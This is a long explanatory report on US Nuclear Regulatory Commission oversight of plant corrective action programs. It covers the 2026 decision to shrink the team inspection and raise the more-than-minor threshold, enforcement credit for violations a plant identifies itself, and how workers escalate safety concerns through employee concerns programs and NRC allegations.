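Inspectors should also consider what is missing from the records. Suppose a plant has a crew of 12 instrument technicians. If they reported as often as the plant's other technicians, they would write about 320 reports a year, but last year they wrote 40. The crew may have spent the year on a large project, or its supervisor may prefer to write one report for many faults. The technicians may also be fixing faults without recording them, or may be afraid to report them.

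An inspector can test these explanations. If operators and engineers wrote 200 reports about instruments in the same year, the instruments had problems, and the people who know them best left the reporting to others. The crew's completed work orders may show repairs with no matching report. The inspector can also talk to the technicians. The NRC suggests asking staff whether they use informal means to deal with problems outside the official program, and a proud technician may answer that more readily than a question about fear.

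If a crew files only forty reports, that counts against the plant, though it is not a violation. Inspectors look first for a low reporting threshold, and the program cannot correct problems that a crew sees but does not report. A manager who presents the short list as evidence of good equipment would have to show that someone had looked for problems.

### What counts as a good program

The NRC divides its criteria into identification, evaluation and correction, the order in which a plant handles a report. Inspectors do not have to apply every criterion to every sample. The table gives the main criteria.

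| Stage | What inspectors look for | What counts against the plant |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | Staff report at a low threshold and promptly tell the control room about faults in safety systems. The plant spots small trends before they grow. | A significant condition that nobody entered. Repeated cases in which staff knew of an ordinary condition adverse to quality and did not record it. Several trends that the NRC noticed first. |
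| Evaluation | The priority fits the possible consequences. Evaluations cover the cause and the extent of the condition. | A significant condition with the wrong priority or no root cause. Repeated evaluations that miss the cause of lesser problems. |
| Correction | Staff finish repairs in a time that fits their importance and evaluate any delay. They track each action to preclude repetition to completion and check that it worked. | Actions to preclude repetition that the plant does not track in the corrective action program. Repeated delays that nobody evaluated. Repeated fixes that left the original problem in place. |

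A single lapse can be enough for a significant condition, but inspectors usually need repeated examples for ordinary conditions. The NRC does not say how many. If the invented plant's planners postponed the pump's bearing replacement once without asking the engineers, an inspector would have one example. If they had also postponed work on a valve, a fan and a battery charger without asking, the inspector could write that the plant does not control its delays.

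Plants may find one criterion easier to meet without improving. To do well on identification, a plant should have had no cross-cutting theme in that area over the previous 12 months. A theme arises when several documented findings share the same organizational weakness. In 2026 the NRC also raised its more-than-minor threshold, which determines which deficiencies become documented findings. A plant whose workers overlook as many problems as before will therefore have fewer findings and be less likely to have a theme. The NRC staff listed an effect on cross-cutting issues among the drawbacks of the change in their paper to the Commission.

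### What a team reports

The NRC leaves minor problems out of most inspection reports. A team inspecting a corrective action program may include them, along with general observations, because it is assessing how well the program works. The NRC's *Guidance for Problem Identification and Resolution Inspection Reports* (2026) requires the team to state which documents it read, what standards it applied, and what it concluded about each of the three stages. The team must also list the numbers of the condition reports it examined, which lets an outsider see what it sampled.

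The same guidance makes a favorable conclusion easier to write than an unfavorable one. Examples of performance deficiencies should support an unfavorable conclusion, and the team must take each example through the NRC's enforcement process. Any other conclusion needs only a brief statement of its basis. Asking for examples protects plants from judgments based on an inspector's vague impressions, which were a common complaint before 2000. But an inspector with a strong suspicion and one good example may find it simpler to call the program effective and mention the example as an observation.

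The 2020 inspection at South Texas followed the older, larger arrangement. The team read the plant's procedures for each step and about 170 condition reports. It approved the reporting threshold and the screening, but criticized how departments analyzed trends. Judging by the report numbers, the plant had opened more than 38,000 reports since the start of 2018, so the team read fewer than one in 200, enough to reveal a common failure but not a rare one.

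### Changes since Davis-Besse

In January 2002, shortly before workers found the cavity at Davis-Besse, the NRC made the team inspection biennial and told inspectors to follow up on three to six selected issues a year between team visits. A year earlier, it had dropped a requirement to consider the collective risk of a plant's maintenance backlog.

After the discovery at Davis-Besse in March 2002, the NRC reversed course and expanded the procedure. In September 2003 it strengthened the residents' routine reviews of condition reports. It also added reviews, every two years, of long-standing problems and of how plants use experience from elsewhere. Each addition corresponds to something that had gone wrong there.

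The NRC expanded the inspection again in 2006, adding the effects of faults that operators work around, more hours for reading condition reports, and its new work on safety culture. In 2010 it added interviews with long-term contractors and an optional look at corporate databases. In 2011 it had inspectors check corrective actions for findings worse than Green, the management of aging equipment in plants with renewed licenses, and the handling of defective parts from suppliers. Most of these changes had a sensible reason, but together they gave the team many subjects to cover besides whether the plant was fixing its problems.

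The NRC staff then comprehensively reviewed this part of the inspection program. They date the review to 2019 and filed the report in 2020. The review led to a December 2021 revision of the procedure, which moved the daily reading of condition reports to the guidance on plant status. The October 2023 revision incorporated further recommendations and gave inspectors more guidance on judging whether a program is effective and documenting their reasons. The NRC also used lessons from Browns Ferry and from Fort Calhoun in Nebraska, two plants that had needed intensive oversight in the early 2010s.

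There was a separate dispute over how often the team should visit. The staff sent the Commission a paper on it in September 2022, and the commissioners voted on it over the following months. Under the NRC's October 2023 procedure, the team still came every two years and had about 250 hours.

### The 2026 decision

The ADVANCE Act of 2024 directed the NRC to find ways to improve its oversight and inspection programs, and a May 2025 executive order directed it to reduce unnecessary burdens in the Reactor Oversight Process. On February 6, 2026, the staff sent the Commission a paper, SECY-26-0014, that proposed ending the routine team inspection. Resident inspectors would cover its subjects in their annual follow-ups instead. A regional office could still send a team if it had concerns about a plant's program, and the staff would write objective criteria for doing so.

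The NRC staff supported this with ten years of results. Inspectors had made 972 findings under Procedure 71152, more than under any other procedure. Twelve were White, and the biennial team found none of them. The staff concluded that residents and regional inspectors were more likely to find significant deficiencies in everyday inspections and annual follow-ups.

The zero means more if the team made a larger share of the 972 findings. If the team had made a tenth of them, and its findings were as likely to be White as the others, there would be a 28 percent chance that none of the twelve was the team's. If it had made a quarter, the chance would be about 3 percent. The comparison also favors the residents, because many findings worse than Green begin with an equipment failure, and a resident hears of a failure within hours. By the time a team arrives a year later, someone has usually assessed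 the failure already.

In *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014*, Commissioner Bradley Crowell objected to judging the inspection by its White findings. He accepted that the team might have produced none but wrote that this "misrepresents the purpose" of the inspection. In his view, the team exists to check whether the plant's own program works. If it does, the plant will find and fix new problems before they become serious, so the team would be expected to find few serious ones.

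This is a good reply to the staff's argument, but it does not show that the team inspection is effective. A team may find nothing serious because the plant has no serious problems or because the team missed them. One could distinguish these cases by comparing the teams' conclusions with what happened at the plants in the following years. If the inspections help, the teams should have been more critical of the plants that later declined. None of the commissioners who defended the team inspection cited such a comparison, or a plant whose decline a team had caught early.

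Crowell also conceded part of the staff's case. He wrote that the inspection had suffered from "excessive scope creep" because the NRC had added lessons from one event after another instead of making more targeted corrections. He thought resident inspectors might be able to take over the reviews of audits, operating experience and the work environment, but he wanted inspectors from outside the site to keep judging the corrective action program itself.

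Crowell also argued that the higher more-than-minor threshold made it more important for someone besides the residents to read the plant's own records, because some deficiencies that the NRC used to publish will appear only there. He cited a dissenting view among the staff that the two changes together could leave performance problems unnoticed until they became more serious. The staff paper records a formal objection to the new screening and lists Region III, the NRC's Midwestern office, as "non-concur".

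The plan for a smaller team came from two other commissioners. David Wright wrote in *Commissioner Wright's Comments on SECY-26-0014* that "history matters", noting that the Commission had considered this inspection several times in seven years. He argued that leaving the work to residents would lose a fresh perspective on the plants' programs. The staff's plan would still have allowed some newcomers, because residents from other sites can do some of the annual follow-ups, but an inspector who spends 13 hours on one pump does not see the whole program.

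In *Commissioner Weaver's Comments on SECY-26-0014*, Douglas Weaver agreed with the staff that better performance justified less oversight. He still wanted to keep the team because an effective corrective action program supports performance in every cornerstone. Of the team's defenders, he was the least critical of the staff's overall case.

Matthew Marzano gave the fullest warning in *Commissioner Marzano's Vote on SECY-26-0014* (2026). He feared that ending the team inspection while also changing the threshold and the treatment of cross-cutting issues could turn a proactive process into a reactive one. Under the staff's plan, the NRC would still send a team to plants that gave cause for concern. But some of that concern would have to come from documented findings, and the NRC was about to document fewer of them. If a plant's program were weak because its workers had stopped reporting, the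 record might contain little to trigger a visit.

On March 25, 2026, the Commission told the staff in the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026) to keep the team but send it every three years, with two fewer members, and limit it to the corrective action program. It approved the higher threshold, as all four of these commissioners had. The staff had already developed this smaller team as an option in an enclosure to their paper.

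In the same decision, the Commission scheduled engineering inspections, in which specialists look for hidden flaws in a plant's design and maintenance, less often than the staff had proposed. The staff had proposed a 175-hour inspection every year, and the Commission made it every three years. Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), a law firm's summary, attributes the idea to Chairman Nieh. Crowell and Marzano had both asked to keep the inspection annual. Crowell considered it one of two inspections that find problems before they become significant, along with the team inspection.

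The two changes together left the plants with fewer inspection hours than the staff had proposed. *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes*, a set of slides by NRC engineers Obadina and Siwy, lists 35 hours a year per site for the restored team and a loss of about 117 in engineering inspection. In a press release, the NRC still estimated the total reduction in baseline hours at 38 percent, the staff's figure. Nieh said in the release that the changes "right-size our oversight program".

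### How many hours remain

The staff's general argument for fewer hours was that the plants run better than they did in 2000. The yearly number of events that the NRC counts as possible steps toward an accident had fallen by about 60 percent in 25 years, and there had been about half as many sudden reactor shutdowns since 2020 as in the first five years. The staff wrote that baseline inspection hours per site had meanwhile fallen only from 2,165 to 2,012 a year. Crowell called this somewhat misleading, because the hours had risen to nearly 2,400 between 2007 and 2012 before falling again. The trends show safer operation, but not how much of it the plants would have kept up with fewer inspections, because nobody has tried that on the present fleet.

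For Procedure 71152, the budgets for a site with two reactors compare as follows.

| Activity | Procedure of October 2023 | Procedure of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trend reviews | 16–24 hours a year | 20–24 hours a year |
| Follow-up of selected issues | 64–84 hours a year, for 4 to 8 issues | 90–110 hours a year, for 7 to 9 issues |
| Team inspection | 212–288 hours every two years | 64–81 hours every three years |
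| Total per year, at the midpoints | about 219 hours | about 146 hours |

Total inspection hours fall by a third. The team's share drops from 125 hours a year to about 24, while the annual follow-up rises from 74 to 100, so inspectors will spend more time on individual problems and much less on the program as a whole. The NRC cut the team's hours twice, first to between 105 and 121 in the May 2026 version of the procedure, and again in September to fit a one-week visit.

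These totals leave out the daily reading and the time inspectors spend on the plant's problem handling during other baseline inspections. The time spent during other inspections is shrinking too, because it is a fixed percentage of fewer hours. If the 10 to 15 percent applied to all the other baseline inspections, it would have come to roughly 170 to 250 hours a year under the old program and would come to about 95 to 145 under the new one, after accounting for the cut in engineering inspections.

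Fewer hours mean that the team reads a smaller sample of reports. The old team also had to cover audits, operating experience and the work environment, so it could not spend all 250 hours on the corrective action program. If it spent 150 hours on the program and read 170 reports, as at South Texas, a new team working at the same pace would read about 80. Suppose that the plant had given too low a priority to 2 percent of its reports, and that the team would want three examples before calling the problem repetitive. A team that read 170 randomly chosen reports would find at least three examples about two times in three, compared with about one time in five for a team that read 80.

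Real teams should do better than this, because they pick their samples and can use what the residents have found over three years. But using that information makes them depend more on the residents, whose view of the plant the team is meant to supplement. The NRC has also removed a sentence that called it a best practice for a resident from the site to join the team, where that resident would have been one of two members.

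Obadina and Siwy list some of the subjects that the team no longer covers, including audits, operating experience and the free flow of information about problems, as optional subjects for the annual follow-up. Inspectors could therefore go several years without examining one of them closely at a given plant, unless something drew their attention to it. This matters most for the interviews about whether people feel free to raise concerns, which used to be part of the team's visit.

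Residents should have time for the additional follow-ups if their offices are adequately staffed. The staff estimated that the other changes would free a net 232 hours of residents' time per site each year, and planned to use 100 to 140 of those hours to help with engineering, security and other specialist inspections. That would leave 92 to 132 hours, while the annual follow-up has grown by about 26. In 2025, seven resident offices were below 90 percent staffed, according to the NRC, though this was better than in earlier years. Marzano worried about overextending residents and about their training for work that specialists used to do, and the Commission ordered new training.

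The new arrangement has no results yet. The one-week team has existed only since September 2026, and the staff plan to finish reviewing the whole revised program in December 2028. Marzano calculated that the first three-year cycle ends a year later, so some plants will not have had a team visit when the staff finish, and hardly any will have had two. He wanted a second assessment in December 2029 to inform any later decision to make the team optional. Crowell asked the staff to say by the end of 2026 which indicators they would use and what would count as a sign of harm. The Commission adopted neither request in its written decision, but it told the staff to assess the combined effect of all the regulatory changes and allowed them to restore inspections if safety performance declines significantly.

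## Enforcement credit for problems a plant finds itself

US nuclear plants record their own violations of federal rules in condition reports, even though NRC inspectors can read those reports. They do so partly because the NRC is lenient about most low-level violations once they are in the corrective action program. The NRC is much harsher about a violation that a company knew of and ignored.

The NRC's Enforcement Policy, which dates from 1980, covers both cases. It is a policy statement, not a regulation, so the Commission can depart from it in a particular case. It is partly meant to encourage companies to find violations promptly and correct them thoroughly. Wright approved the latest revision in *Proposed Revisions to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Enforcement Policy* while he was the NRC's chairman, and it took effect on February 27, 2026. The NRC (2026) summarizes the changes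 in a notice and mentions none to the conditions described below.

### Conditions for a non-cited violation

The NRC records a non-cited violation in an inspection report without issuing a formal notice of violation. A notice normally requires the company to explain in writing why the violation occurred, what steps it has taken and will take, and when it will fully comply. A non-cited violation requires no reply, though the company can dispute it.

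Most violations at reactors come with a finding color. For some others the NRC uses an older scale of four severity levels, from I (the most serious) to IV. These include violations that caused actual harm, violations that hindered the NRC's oversight, such as inaccurate records, and willful ones. A Green or Severity Level IV violation normally becomes non-cited if the NRC has inspected and accepted the company's corrective action program and the violation meets four conditions:

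1. The company has entered it in the corrective action program, to restore compliance and address recurrence.
2. The company restores compliance within a time that fits the violation's significance, or can show that it has plans to.
3. The violation is not a repeat that an earlier corrective action should have prevented. A repeat can still qualify if the NRC was not the one to find it. This condition applies only to violations with a severity level.
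4. The violation is not willful.

The first condition gives a company its most direct reason to want a written record, because an unrecorded violation cannot qualify.

The NRC makes a narrow exception to the fourth condition. When a technician signs for a check he skipped, for example, the violation can still be non-cited if the company found it and promptly told the NRC, the technician was a low-level employee, managers weren't involved, lax supervision wasn't the cause, and the company responded firmly enough to deter others. The NRC's enforcement director must also approve.

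Recording a problem does not protect a company that fails to act on it. If a company refuses to correct even a minor violation within a reasonable time, and so willfully lets it continue, the NRC should treat the violation as more than minor.

### One violation, found in two ways

Suppose the invented plant's procedure for its emergency cooling pump specifies the old grease, but a crew used the new one. That violates Criterion V, the rule on following procedures. Engineers conclude that the pump could not have run for 30 days, so it was inoperable. The second pump was available, and the calculated risk is low enough for a Green finding.

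The engineer who investigates the eight bearing reports might discover the mistake and write a condition report. Or nobody might connect the reports, and a resident inspector might notice that the drum in the storeroom doesn't match the procedure, after which the plant enters the violation in its program and replaces the grease. Either case would normally end in a non-cited violation, because the conditions for that treatment don't depend on who found the problem when the finding is Green and the plant has an accepted program.

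Who finds a problem makes a smaller difference to what happens afterward. Under the NRC's *Issue Screening Directions* (2026), just before inspectors assign a finding a cross-cutting area, they consider whether the licensee identified it. In long-standing NRC practice, a Green violation that the plant found gets a brief entry in the inspection report and no cross-cutting area, so it does not count toward a theme. The same violation found by an inspector would get a cross-cutting area.

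In January 2026 the Commission approved labeling findings by cross-cutting area instead of by the narrower aspect, according to the NRC. If workers walked past a leak without reporting it, inspectors would now attribute the finding to problem identification and resolution in general, not to a high reporting threshold.

Filing a report is also not enough for a plant to count as the finder. Under the NRC's usual definition, inspectors can count as having found a problem the plant had already recorded if they show that the plant misjudged it. For example, if a condition report said "bearing warm, keep watching" and an inspector worked out that the grease was wrong, the inspector would have identified the violation.

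In other situations, the outcome depends more on who found the problem.

| Situation | The plant found it | An NRC inspector found it |
|---|---|---|
| Green violation, accepted program | Non-cited | Non-cited |
| Green violation, program not accepted | Non-cited, if the company corrects it or commits to specific action by the end of the inspection | Normally a notice of violation |
| Severity Level IV violation that an earlier fix should have prevented | Can be non-cited | Normally a notice of violation |
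| Willful act by a low-level employee | Can be non-cited, with approval | Normally a notice of violation, possibly at a higher severity level |
| White finding | Follow-up inspection only | Follow-up inspection and closer oversight of the plant |

When the NRC has not accepted a company's corrective action program, a violation revealed by an event does not normally earn the credit if its cause was obvious or the company missed an earlier chance to find it. The NRC's acceptance is therefore valuable to a plant, and it now depends partly on a team that visits for one week every three years.

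Fines also depend on who found the violation, though the NRC seldom fines a company over a finding with a color. For the more serious severity levels, the NRC starts from a base amount and gives one credit for identifying the violation and another for correcting it promptly and thoroughly. A company that earns both credits normally pays nothing, one that earns a single credit pays the base amount, and one that earns neither pays double. With a base of $100,000, finding the violation first would save the company $100,000 whether or not it also earned credit for the correction. For a first, non-willful Severity Level III violation in two years, however, the NRC usually considers only the correction. Morgan Lewis' *SECY-24-0009 Explained* (2025) reports that the revised policy clarifies how the NRC applies the two credits and defines terms such as "repetitive" and "isolated".

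A large reactor earns $100,000 in less than three hours, so avoiding a fine of that size is probably a weaker motive than avoiding the extra inspections and publicity that come with a serious violation.

### White findings since January 2026

The NRC uses a table called the Action Matrix to decide how closely to oversee each plant. A plant whose results are all Green is in Column 1. A White finding normally moves it to Column 2, where it gets a supplemental inspection, and enough further problems move it to Column 3 or beyond.

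On January 26, 2026, the Commission decided that a White finding identified by the licensee would no longer count in the matrix, though inspectors would still follow it up before closing it. Suppose the second cooling pump had been out of service for part of the time that the first one had the wrong grease in it, and the calculated risk came out as White. The plant would now stay in Column 1 if it found the mistake itself, but move to Column 2 if the resident inspector found it. Morgan Lewis explains that the NRC wanted to give plants a reason to identify White findings themselves.

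The incentive applies to few cases. According to the NRC, the yearly average of findings worse than Green has been about 70 percent lower since 2015 than it was from 2000 to 2014. A mechanic who sees water under a pump is unlikely to be thinking about the Action Matrix, but a manager might be when deciding whether to have engineers recheck an old calculation, since that could reveal a problem. The change makes it easier for the manager to order the recheck.

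In the same decision, the Commission also weakened the incentive, because several White results no longer move a plant from Column 2 to Column 3. A plant in Column 1 can avoid a downgrade by finding its own White problem before an inspector does, but a plant already in Column 2 for one White finding has less to gain from finding the next one first.

The effect of the credit also depends on what "licensee-identified" means, which the Commission told the staff to define clearly for White findings. The emergency generator failed during a test the plant had scheduled, but the failure itself revealed the fault. If scheduled tests count as identification, plants could claim credit for many White findings without looking any harder than before. Otherwise, the credit would go mainly to plants that find problems before equipment fails, which is rarer and more useful.

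### The new test for a minor problem

An inspector with a concern first asks whether the plant failed to meet a requirement or a standard it had adopted, and whether it could have foreseen and prevented the failure. If both are true, the inspector decides whether the failure is more than minor. A failure that is more than minor becomes a finding.

Until this year, inspectors answered general questions, such as whether a failure could "reasonably be viewed as a precursor to a significant event". The NRC's *Summary of the Staff's Evaluation of the Proposed More-than-Minor (MTM) Screening Criteria* notes that the guidance never defined that phrase. It also gives examples of Green findings that had little or no effect on safety, including a missing technical assumption in a calculation and minor lapses in the control of parts. The same Green rating could apply to equipment that could not work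 and to an arithmetic error that affected nothing.

The Commission approved a stricter test on March 25, 2026. The failure must now have had an actual impact, which the NRC defines separately for each cornerstone. For events that can start an accident, an unplanned reactor shutdown would qualify, but a fault that might have caused one later would not. For safety systems, the equipment must have been inoperable or unavailable, or a design error must have removed the basis for presuming it would work. A loss of safety margin that leaves the system operable is minor.

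Under the new test, using the wrong grease in the pump is more than minor if the engineers conclude that the pump could not have run for 30 days. If they conclude that it could have run for 30 days but not for 60, the mistake is minor. Under the old test, an inspector could have called that mistake a precursor and documented it.

After hearing from colleagues, the staff widened the test to all inoperable equipment, so that it would cover equipment that was operable only because the plant had taken a compensatory measure. They also allowed inspectors to document a problem that fails the test if headquarters agrees and the problem is new in kind, has recurred without effective correction, or involves a substantial loss of margin or backup protection.

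The new screening directions took effect on May 18, 2026. In August the NRC added the criteria to its radiation safety guidance and made other changes to that guidance, according to its *Change Notice 26-035* (2026). A compromised ability to assess a worker's radiation dose could previously make a finding worse than Green, but now it only shows that a failure is more than minor. So in radiation safety, the NRC has lowered the ranking of some problems as well as documenting fewer small ones.

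### How consistent the old test was

The staff wanted a more objective test because they thought inspectors applied the old one inconsistently. The best-known audit, the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the NRC's Nuclear Power Reactor Inspection Issue Screening* (2021), does not settle whether inspectors did. It concluded that the staff screened issues in accordance with the agency's guidance, and the faults it found were in the records. Auditors examined 142 violations from 2017 to 2020 that the NRC had handled with severity levels, and found 50 entered incorrectly in the NRC's database. Thirteen should not have been in that category.

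Inspectors do not apply the more-than-minor questions to violations with severity levels, so these errors are weak evidence of how well inspectors answered those questions. Inspectors can also follow the guidance and still disagree about what a precursor is.

The history of Green findings is better evidence. The NRC's four regions documented very different numbers of them, with the widest gap in 2013. The regions moved closer together after the NRC trained inspectors in 2015 to apply the threshold more uniformly. From 2015 to 2020, findings identified by inspectors fell much more steeply than findings revealed by equipment failures. Equipment failures are obvious, so the difference suggests that inspectors had changed how they judged doubtful cases, though the NRC also revised its examples of minor issues in 2019 and cut back inspections during the pandemic.

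This supports the staff's claim that the old test left a lot to judgment, but it also shows that training helped. The staff replied that they had given the training only once and that its effect was fading as inspectors left. They could have repeated it, and they could have defined the old terms more exactly without moving the threshold, for example by stating how much lost margin counts. Instead, the NRC made the test clearer and stricter at the same time, so it will be hard to tell which change caused any drop in findings.

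### The dispute over what changes

The staff mainly argues that the revision affects only what the NRC documents, because plants must still correct every violation, including minor ones. The staff also looked at five other federal agencies, including the Federal Aviation Administration and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, and concluded that they too concentrate formal enforcement on serious, willful or repeated violations.

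The legal duty is the same, but a published finding also tells the public what went wrong, can count toward a cross-cutting theme, and gives the next inspector something to check. The only full account of the pump with the wrong grease may be in the plant's database if it is now a minor case. If the plant changes the pump's grease, closes the report and leaves the wrong drums on the shelf, a new resident inspector who arrives the following year would have no published finding that pointed to the drums.

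The staff anticipated part of this problem and considered whether strictly requiring actual impact might hide an underlying weakness when a plant quickly restores its equipment. Inspection reports will therefore have a new section, headed "Noteworthy Corrective Action Documents Generated as a Result of this Inspection", where inspectors can give a condition report's number and a short description so that later inspectors can check the fix. But the section is for reports that the inspection prompted, and a listing is not an enforcement action.

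Crowell voted for the new test because years of training and clarification had not fixed the old one. But he noted that nobody yet knew how many deficiencies would now appear only in the plants' own corrective action programs, the concern that led him to defend the team inspection. He wanted the NRC to evaluate the new threshold by the end of 2027, and later to use the teams' observations to check how plants were treating problems newly classed as minor. If plants corrected those problems as carefully as before, that would support the staff's claim.

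The new test would have been hard to apply to the boric acid at Davis-Besse. In 2000 nobody had shown that the deposits on the reactor lid had made anything inoperable, so an inspector who objected to the incomplete cleaning would probably have had to call it minor. The exception for recurring problems fits well, because the deposits had come back outage after outage, but an inspector would have had to connect the deposits from different outages and persuade headquarters.

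Another rule allows the NRC to leave doubtful matters with the plant. When a requirement is unclear, inspectors can drop an issue that could not be worse than Green if resolving it would take more effort than it is worth. After the on-site work ends, managers must review open issues every week and consider dropping them under this rule. The rule frees inspectors for more important work, but the plant may then be the only one to follow up on the issue.

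### Reasons to write less

Every condition report also gives the NRC something to ask about. The NRC does not normally cite a company for failing to report a condition it did not know about, but it normally does cite one that had the information and failed to recognize that it had to report the condition. Suppose a technician's condition report contains firm evidence that the emergency generator could not have started for three weeks, and nobody sends the NRC the required written report. The condition report proves that the company had the information. A company that never looked would be less likely to be cited for the missing report, but not looking can itself violate Criterion XVI.

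The reports can also come up in court. In US civil cases, each side can usually demand the other's relevant internal documents, and federal courts have mostly refused to exempt a company's self-criticism. An injured contractor might ask for every earlier report about the machine that hurt him. State regulators deciding whether customers should pay for a long outage may ask for the cause analysis. A company's lawyers could reasonably worry about a report that reads "third time this year, nobody cares". It is hard to know how often such worries change what people write, because nobody can count the reports that were never written.

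A company can get into worse trouble by contradicting its records, as FENOC did at Davis-Besse. In autumn 2001 it gave the NRC a more favorable account of its past inspections of the reactor lid than the plant's reports and videotapes supported. Even without those records, FENOC would have had to explain the hole later found in the lid. The NRC proposed a fine of $5.45 million in 2005. The next year the company admitted that employees had knowingly made false statements, and agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution.

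Plants can ask workers to describe what they saw and leave out blame and guesses, which can reduce the legal risk without discouraging reports. But if workers stop mentioning earlier failures out of caution, the screening committee may treat a generator's second breakdown as its first. Citing the earlier report's number can avoid both problems.

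## Why routine reporting can reduce use of employee concerns programs and NRC allegations

A worker at a US nuclear plant who thinks something is unsafe can tell a supervisor, write a condition report, go to the plant's employee concerns program (ECP), or submit an allegation to the NRC. If the first two channels work well, workers should seldom need the other two. There are good reasons to think this is partly true, though plant managers also have an interest in believing it, because allegations bring inspectors and bad publicity.

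### Four ways to raise a concern

No federal rule requires a plant to have an employee concerns program (ECP), but NRC inspectors check that workers have a way to raise concerns in confidence, without line managers' influence, and get a timely resolution. A typical ECP is an office of a few people who interview the worker, investigate the concern or find someone else who can, and report to an executive who does not run the department involved.

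The NRC defines an allegation as an unverified claim that something improper or inadequate has happened in an activity it regulates. A worker can make one by phone, by letter or by talking to the resident inspector.

| Channel | Speed | Confidentiality | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | Minutes | The supervisor knows who spoke, but nothing has to go in writing | None, if the concern is about the supervisor's own decisions |
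| Condition report | Hours for the control room's check, about a day for screening | Little, since many people can read the report and it usually carries the writer's name | Some, since screeners come from several departments, but they all work for the plant |
| ECP | Usually weeks | ECP staff know the name and keep it from line management | Outside line management but inside the company |
| Allegation to the NRC | Hours if there is an immediate danger, otherwise often months | The NRC protects the name, with some exceptions | Outside the company |

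Employee concerns programs and NRC allegations are slower than routine reporting but more independent, so a worker who uses them waits longer for a more impartial hearing. For a leaking pump, the wait isn't worthwhile unless the faster channels have failed.

Workers may use the channels in any order. In a 1996 policy statement, the NRC said it normally expects them to raise concerns with their employer first, because the employer is responsible for safety, but that they are free to go to the NRC at any time. Federal law forbids retaliation in either case.

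### One concern, taken up the ladder

Suppose a mechanic at a nuclear plant reports water under an emergency cooling pump. Two weeks later the database shows that an engineer closed the report with the words "condensation, no action". Nobody has told the mechanic, who remembers that the water was warm and thinks it came from the pump.

Asking the supervisor is the quickest way to sort this out. The supervisor might phone the engineer, who may not have known the water was warm because the report didn't mention it. Many concerns would end with that call. But the supervisor might instead say that engineering has decided and the crew has other work to do.

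The mechanic can then write a second condition report that cites the first by number and adds a temperature reading. This gives the screening committee a specific disagreement to review, and the shift manager must reconsider whether the pump is operable. If the same engineer closes this report too, the mechanic has no routine options left.

An ECP investigator could read both reports and ask an engineer from another plant for a second opinion, but cannot declare the pump inoperable. The technical question therefore has to go back to the control room and the corrective action program, this time with someone monitoring the response. The investigator will not name the mechanic, but an engineer who has seen the mechanic's name on two reports about the same puddle will probably guess who raised the concern.

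If the mechanic tells the resident inspector instead, the inspector can walk to the pump that day. For less urgent concerns, staff at the NRC's regional office decide whether to inspect it themselves or ask the company to look into it and reply. The company may therefore end up investigating itself again, but this time the NRC will read its answer. The NRC then writes to the mechanic with its conclusion. From 2020 to 2024, it substantiated about 22 percent of concerns about reactors, according to its *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report*. An unsubstantiated concern may still be true if the evidence is gone or was never recorded.

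### The argument for routine reporting

The mechanic needed three further steps because one closing note left out its reasons. The argument that good routine reporting makes such steps rarer depends on four premises:

1. Most concerns begin as technical problems, like the warm water, and not as disputes between people.
2. A routine report about equipment accuses nobody, so a worker can file one without starting a quarrel.
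3. A visible answer settles most concerns.
4. The concerns that remain leave a record, which makes it easier for an ECP or the NRC to judge them.

If these are true, a plant whose workers trust the corrective action program should have fewer ECP cases and allegations without anyone discouraging them.

Discrimination, which here means punishing someone for raising a safety concern, was the largest single category of concerns in the NRC's 2024 figures. Wrongdoing, meaning willful or careless violations, was larger when the NRC included related categories such as falsified records. The chilling effect, the perception that the employer discourages people from raising concerns, ranked third. These figures at first seem to contradict the idea that most concerns begin as technical problems, but companies themselves reported 48 percent of the wrongdoing concerns, so about half of that category did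 not involve workers bypassing their managers.

The discrimination complaints are more informative. To get an investigation, a worker must present facts suggesting that the employer took an adverse action partly because of the worker's legally protected activity, usually raising a safety concern, and that those responsible knew of that activity. A complaint that passes this test therefore usually began with an earlier concern, which may well have been technical. In 2024, 41 percent of the discrimination concerns about reactors passed. Many of the other 59 percent may have been ordinary disputes about jobs and discipline, which better handling of condition reports would hardly affect. The first premise is therefore plausible for some allegations but not all, and the NRC does not publish how many started as condition reports.

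The second premise is true, on paper, of most reports about equipment. "Seal dripping" names nobody, but someone installed the seal, someone may have approved a cheaper one, and a repair may delay the end of an outage. Whether people take a report as criticism depends partly on how common reports are. Colleagues may ask why someone filed a report where almost nobody does, but one more reveals little about its author where every mechanic files several a year. A low threshold therefore helps make the premise true, but only after enough people have started reporting. The staff of NIST's research reactor had not reached that point, and they expected managers to use the new program against them.

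Research in hospitals provides some evidence for the third premise. *Predictors and outcomes of patient safety culture in hospitals* reports correlations from a survey of about 6,000 hospital staff. How often staff said that errors get reported had a correlation of 0.38 with how much feedback and communication they received about errors, the highest of the ten workplace features measured, and only 0.12 with a non-punitive response to errors. If nuclear workers are similar, answering reports may matter more than promising not to punish anyone. But the same people rated both reporting and feedback in one questionnaire, so a generally good opinion of the hospital would raise both ratings. The survey also did not ask whether people who got no answer took their concerns elsewhere.

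A wrong answer can also settle a concern that should have stayed open. If the engineer had politely explained that the room is humid and the pipes sweat in summer, the mechanic might have accepted it, and the leak would have continued. A drop in allegations is therefore a good sign only if the explanations that produced it were correct.

I think the fourth premise is the strongest. An ECP investigator who has two condition reports knows what the mechanic saw, when, and who decided that it was condensation. Without them, the investigator would have to reconstruct a conversation that the supervisor may remember differently. The record also helps a worker who later complains of retaliation, because it can show that the worker raised a safety concern and when.

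The same record makes it harder to stay anonymous. If only one person ever wrote about warm water under that pump, any later question about it points to that person. A worker who foresees this may go to the ECP or the NRC without writing a condition report. The record also makes escalation easier because workers can use it to prove their case, so a good program might produce a few more allegations.

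### What a condition report cannot carry

A condition report goes to many readers quickly. This is useful for a leaking pump and harmful for some other concerns.

Retaliation is the clearest example of a concern that condition reporting is poorly suited to handle. A mechanic who got a bad appraisal after reporting a leak cannot expect the screening committee to assign the appraisal an owner and a due date, and the manager who wrote it might be able to read the report. The NRC accepts that a plant may handle some issues that are not conditions adverse to quality through another channel, such as an employee concerns program. A worker who wants a remedy such as reinstatement or back pay must complain to the Department of Labor within 180 days of the retaliation, and waiting for an internal answer does not normally extend that deadline.

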